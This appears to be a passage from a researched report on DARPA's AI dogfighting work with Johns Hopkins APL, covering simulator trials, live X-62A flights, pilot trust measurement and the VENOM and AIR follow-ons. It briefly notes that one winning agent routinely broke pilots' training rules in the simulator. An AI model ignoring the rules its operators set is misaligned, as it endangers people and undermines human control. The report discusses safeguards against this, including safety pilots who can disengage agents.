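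On the other hand, Banger could pull 9 G in the simulator without feeling it. In a real jet he would have had to tense his legs and abdomen and control his breathing to stay conscious. The Navy commander went home and took a nap after once holding 9 G for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge. Banger's last and best fight depended on this kind of turning, so he might have lost it sooner in a real jet.

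These effects work in opposite directions, and the match result cannot show which was larger. Fights between two human pilots in the same headsets would have shown how much the equipment hindered a pilot, but DeMay and colleagues report none.

### One pilot and five fights

If Banger and Falco had been equally likely to win each fight, Falco would have won all five about 3% of the time. The score is therefore good evidence that Falco was better than Banger under these rules. It is weaker evidence of how much better, because an agent with only a 55% chance of winning each fight would still sweep all five about once in 20 tries. Falco made 15 gun attacks and Banger made none, which suggests that the gap was much wider than that.

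Banger was also still learning. He lasted longer in each fight, and five fights gave him little time to find a counter to an opponent he had only watched before. A human also lost five fights in Lockheed Martin's match, but that pilot may have been Banger again. DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so that other pilots could try to beat the agents, which would have more directly addressed the possible reliance on one pilot.

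### What DARPA and APL concluded

People at DARPA differed on how ready the technology was. In a speech before the final's first fight, the agency's acting deputy director, David Honey, said its tools were ready for weapons designers to use. Mock called the result "a giant leap" but not a definitive test, and said that DARPA had AI that worked "in this specific scenario". Javorsek said the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. He said he would count the event a success if it convinced even a couple of pilots. He estimated that even a perfect system would need about ten years to reach a combat fighter like the F-16.

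APL made one of the broadest claims. In the abstract of their article, DeMay and colleagues write that the program showed AI agents "could surpass the performance of human experts". Their conclusion is narrower: the top teams beat expert pilots "albeit with some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". The evidence supports the narrower claim. Two agents outflew and outshot at least one expert pilot under conditions that the abstract omits: the agents had exact data, and the rules scored a head-on shot as highly as one from behind.

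## From simulator to real jet: APL's work in Air Combat Evolution

After the trials, APL took on a larger job as ACE's experiment integration team. DARPA had split ACE among contractors, which it calls performers. Some wrote the agents, some studied pilots' trust and some prepared aircraft, and APL had to make their work fit together. APL's program manager, Christopher DeMay, said in an April 2021 APL press release that the laboratory was "providing technical direction and coordination between DARPA and the nine performers".

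APL also continued to build the simulator and the opponents. It extended the simulator from one-against-one fights to fights of up to two against two, and added missiles and safety considerations.

### Two against one

In February 2021, APL hosted Scrimmage 1, the first follow-up to the trials. Two friendly F-16s worked as a team against a single enemy. The trials had allowed only a gun, but these aircraft also carried a simulated missile for more distant targets.

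An agent that flies with a teammate could shoot it down. Dan Javorsek, still DARPA's program manager, said the new fights let the agency assess how agents handled restrictions on firing without a clear path to the target, according to AIAA's *DARPA Tests AI Dogfighting in Two-Versus-One Simulations* (2021). He saw this as a step in building trust, and pilots would have little reason to fly beside an agent that ignored such a restriction. APL reported no scores, so it is hard to judge how well the agents cooperated.

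Javorsek was more concerned about the move to real aircraft. He said in The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* that earlier efforts had been "brittle" at this step because some agents relied too heavily on quirks of the simulator. An agent trained in JSBSim has flown only JSBSim's version of an F-16. If that version loses speed in a hard turn a little more slowly than the real jet, the agent will plan turns that the jet can't complete.

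### Why the plan changed

DARPA first planned three phases: simulation, then subscale uncrewed aircraft, then full-scale aircraft in 2023 (DARPA, 2020). A subscale aircraft is much smaller and cheaper than a fighter and has nobody aboard, so a crash does limited harm.

In April 2021, APL still expected live subscale dogfights later that year. In the last phase, planned for late 2023 and 2024, an AI agent would fly an L-39, a full-scale jet trainer, against real opponents. While the aerospace company Calspan worked on a performance model of the L-39, APL was moving algorithms from the simulator onto its own subscale aircraft to find problems early.

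The agents instead flew the X-62A, or VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft, and a recent upgrade let AI agents control it, with a safety pilot aboard to take over. Ryan Hefron, by then DARPA's program manager, said in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that using the X-62A meant "skipping the planned subscale phase" and saved a year or more.

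That seems to conflict with Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation*, which lists "live subscale aircraft" among the things the laboratory developed for ACE. The two statements probably refer to different things, since APL had small aircraft for its own risk-reduction work, while DARPA dropped the program phase in which agents would have fought in such aircraft. APL reports neither the number of subscale flights nor their results, so it isn't clear how much they helped.

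Skipping the phase meant losing a place where agents could fail without serious consequences. But a small drone handles very differently from an F-16, and many lessons from it might not have applied to the jet. With the X-62A, the program relied on safety pilots for protection and collected data from the kind of aircraft that was relevant to its goals.

### How ADOM connects the agents to the jet

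APL's main technical contribution to the flights was the ACE Distributed Operations Manager (ADOM), a software framework integrated into the X-62A. It connects the jet to agents from all the performers, so the test team can change agents without building a new connection for each. APL's autonomy framework had done a similar job in the trials.

Nobody fires live weapons in the jet tests, so APL wrote models that simulate the gun and missiles. It also put training rules and safety protocols into the software. These matter because Heron's agent had routinely broken pilots' training rules in the simulator. Before the secretary of the Air Force flew in the jet in 2024, the APL team monitored these rules in the software to find possible problems.

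Communication links connect the parts and show the pilots and the ground test team what is happening. A safety pilot who doesn't know what the agent is trying to do will find it harder to tell an aggressive maneuver from a fault.

In a June 2024 APL press release, Mike Avera, APL's technical lead for ACE, said, "Without ADOM, the AI agents can't fly the X-62A." This is plausible as a description of ACE's setup, because an agent needs data on the fight and a route for its commands, and ADOM integrates the agents with the aircraft. It doesn't mean that no other software could do the job. APL has not described ADOM in enough detail to show how it shares the work with the aircraft's own autonomy system, or whether it blocks a command that would break a rule or only raises an alarm.

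Much of APL's work was coordination. For every ACE flight test since late 2022, it has managed changes to the agents, planned test points, network limits, control laws and the software aboard the jet. These parts came from different organisations, and a change to one could disrupt another.

### The first flights

The X-62A made 12 AI test flights between December 1 and 16, 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). ACE shared the flights with AFRL's Autonomous Air Combat Operations program. AFRL's agents practised fighting a simulated opponent beyond visual range, and ACE's agents practised dogfights against simulated AI opponents. Engineers could swap one program's software for the other's in minutes, and several times the two programs flew within hours of each other.

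EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL supplied ACE's agents. APL also integrated the other developers' agents and coordinated the changes to everyone's software. Its own agents had served only as practice opponents in the trials, but now flew the same jet as the companies' agents. DARPA did not present these flights as a contest, in which APL's dual role could have given it an advantage, and neither DARPA nor APL has published a ranking of the four agents.

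The agents started from varied positions and used simulated weapons. Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said was to be expected. DARPA disclosed nothing more about the differences, according to DefenseScoop's *AI agents take control of modified F-16 fighter jet*. They could have been small errors in the flight model, delays in the controls or poorer tactics, and each would need a different fix. The flights showed that the agents could control a real fighter, but without more detail, outsiders cannot check how well APL's simulator had predicted the agents' performance.

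### Dogfights against a crewed F-16

In September 2023, an AI agent in the X-62A flew against a human pilot in another F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these flights the first in-air tests of AI against a human pilot. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) gives the most detailed account of the flying. The team went from installing live agents in the jet to testing them against a human pilot in less than a year. Across 21 test flights, it changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight on average.

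The agents began with defensive maneuvers and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. The jets came as close as 2,000 ft at 1,200 mph. That was probably their closing speed, which would put them little more than a second from a collision. The distance was still four times the minimum in pilots' training rules.

The larger distance takes away most of the value of the head-on attack that won the trials. At 1,200 mph, or 1,760 ft per second, a perfect pass under the trials' scoring that began at 3,000 ft and ended at 2,000 ft would do

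1,000² / (2 × 2,500 × 1,760) ≈ 0.11

of damage. The opponent would keep almost nine-tenths of its health. ACE's weapons models may have scored hits differently, but an agent that had to keep this far away would need to win mostly by outmaneuvering its opponent.

Kohler gives no score and names no winner, so it is unclear whether the agents were better than the human pilots. The safety record is clearer. The pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off independently, and none had to during the dogfights. That is a good result for a kind of software the Air Force had previously kept out of flight-critical systems, but it covers only the dogfights, and 21 flights are too few to reveal rare failures.

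The flights also did not answer the complaint that the agents in the trials had received perfect data. The X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The agents therefore did not have to find an opponent with the jet's own radar or cope with jamming, and the opponent was a partner in a planned test. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that judging the project by its dogfights "misses the point". He saw dogfighting as a problem the team had to solve so that it could start testing this kind of AI in the air.

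On May 2, 2024, Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A while AI flew it. APL says its agents and those of other performers controlled the jet before and during this flight. Kendall had already said that ACE's progress contributed to his decision to go ahead with uncrewed aircraft that would accompany crewed fighters. His flight was a strong public show of confidence but added little technical evidence beyond the 2023 tests.

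### How researchers measured trust

ACE's other main task was to find out whether pilots would let an agent fly while they did something else. APL was technical advisor on trust assessment, and other organisations did the measuring. SoarTech, one of the eight teams in the trials, won a contract for the work, and its partners included the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory.

The Iowa laboratory used the L-29, a two-seat jet trainer. A test pilot sat in the back, wired to sensors, while a second pilot acted as the AI and flew combat maneuvers. This let the researchers study pilots in real flight before any agent was ready to fly a jet. The results are limited, however, because a stand-in who flies like a human can't show how a passenger would react to tactics like those of Heron's agent.

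*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes SoarTech's approach to measuring a pilot's trust in the agent. Some of the measures are physiological, such as heart rate and skin conductance, which changes with sweating. Eye tracking shows where the pilot is looking. A pilot who trusts the agent can attend to other tasks, while one who doesn't will probably keep checking the flight. The researchers also recorded whether the pilot took back control.

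None of these signals measures trust directly. A hard turn can raise a pilot's heart rate whoever is flying, and a pilot may stare at the opponent out of habit. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022), an Iowa master's thesis, addressed part of this problem by studying how pilots' workload varies with the phase of a fight and the aircraft's relative positions. A pilot's decision to take over from the agent is a clearer signal, but it can be the right decision, and researchers can't judge that without also knowing how well the agent was performing.

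### When trust is calibrated

That comparison is the core of calibrated trust. Taylor uses a definition by Okamura and Yamada with three probabilities:

- P_auto is the probability that the agent will succeed at the task.
- P_man is the probability that the pilot would succeed without the agent.
- P_trust is the pilot's own estimate of P_auto.

A pilot over-trusts the agent when P_trust > P_man > P_auto, and under-trusts it when P_trust < P_man < P_auto. Suppose a pilot would win 60% of fights of a certain kind (P_man) and the agent would win 40% (P_auto). If the pilot thinks the agent would win 80% (P_trust), the pilot will wrongly leave it in control. If the agent would actually win 80% but the pilot thinks it would win 40%, the pilot will wrongly take over.

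The definition concerns only who should fly, so some mistaken beliefs don't affect it. If the agent would win 80% of the fights and the pilot believes it would win 95%, the pilot is overconfident in the agent but still right to let it fly. Letting it fly could become the wrong choice in a harder fight, if the agent's chances fall below the pilot's and the pilot fails to notice.

SoarTech built a virtual-reality cockpit with cues to keep the pilot's estimate accurate. One showed whether the aircraft was in an offensive, neutral or defensive position. Another estimated the agent's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and a third warned of upcoming hard turns. Pilots found the first cue useful, though some wanted it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The win estimate was hard to calculate, and the turn warning wasn't fully working when pilots tried it. The agents revised their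 assessments several times a second, so SoarTech had to slow the display enough for people to follow.

Taylor points out that good calibration sometimes means telling the pilot to trust the system less. This is in slight tension with ACE's stated goal of increasing trust, because the two aims agree only while pilots trust the agents less than they should.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), a study partly funded through ACE, reports the most recent results. Pilots flew live combat maneuvers with a simulated autonomous agent in control and did other tasks related to the fight. They flew with and without a system designed to help them divide their attention between those tasks and monitoring the agent. The researchers measured where the pilots looked, how they held their heads, and their workload, task performance and trust. With the system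 on, trust and task performance rose and workload fell. The abstract does not give the number of pilots or the size of these effects, so readers cannot judge from it whether the improvement would matter in a cockpit.

Together, the results are encouraging, since a pilot who knows when to watch the agent should have more attention left for other work. But the higher trust may not be calibrated, because pilots who stopped watching the agent would also report more trust, do better at their other tasks and feel less busy. The difference would show when the agent made a mistake. A stronger test would have the stand-in fly well in some fights and badly in others. If the system calibrates trust, pilots should trust the agent more when it flies well and less when it flies badly, and take over when it starts to lose.

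Testing with an AI agent in the X-62A would be more realistic than testing with a stand-in. DARPA held a trust event in simulators in January 2023 and planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year. Kohler's account of the 2023 flights includes no trust measurements.

### VENOM and Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements

There is only one X-62A, and in September 2022 the commander of the Air Force Test Center said it was "booked solid" for the next two or three years. That year DARPA asked companies to convert F-16s into test aircraft for ACE, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA to outfit F-16D jet fighter with artificial intelligence (AI)*. The request was probably an early step towards the Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM), a joint Air Force and DARPA project that began under ACE. Viper is a nickname for the F-16.

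VENOM adds an autonomy kit to standard F-16s. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot use a switch to pass control to an AI agent and take it back, according to DARPA (2026). King reports in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* that the physical changes include an auto-throttle, which lets the agent control thrust as well as steering. Test flights to check that the modified jets worked safely began in June 2026, and an agent first controlled one in July, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. Pilots stay in the cockpit to monitor the agents.

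These jets will serve DARPA's follow-on program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR). AIR moves from dogfights to combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range, first with F-16s and then with an uncrewed aircraft. It also addresses problems that ACE left aside. According to DARPA's *AIR*, agents will have to work with the aircraft's sensors and account for deception and for uncertain knowledge of both sides. DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI ‘reinforcements’ to bolster US air combat capability* (2022) reported that DARPA planned to spend $70 million on research awards over four years.

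James Valpiani, AIR's program manager until July 2026, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform, and whether people can trust it, in the confusion of war. AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, so the harder questions are about fights in which neither side has complete information about the other.

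Little public information is available about APL's role in AIR. HigherGov, a website that collects federal contract records, lists a DARPA order to the laboratory titled "AI Reinforcements (AIR)", worth $6.0 million and running from May 2023 to May 2025. DARPA awarded it without competition and classed it as research program support services. The classification suggests advice or integration, as in ACE, but the record doesn't describe the work.

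None of the public documents found on VENOM names APL. DARPA says several ACE performers designed and integrated the autonomy kit but does not identify them. APL could have been one of them, since it had already connected agents to the X-62A, but there is no direct evidence of this.
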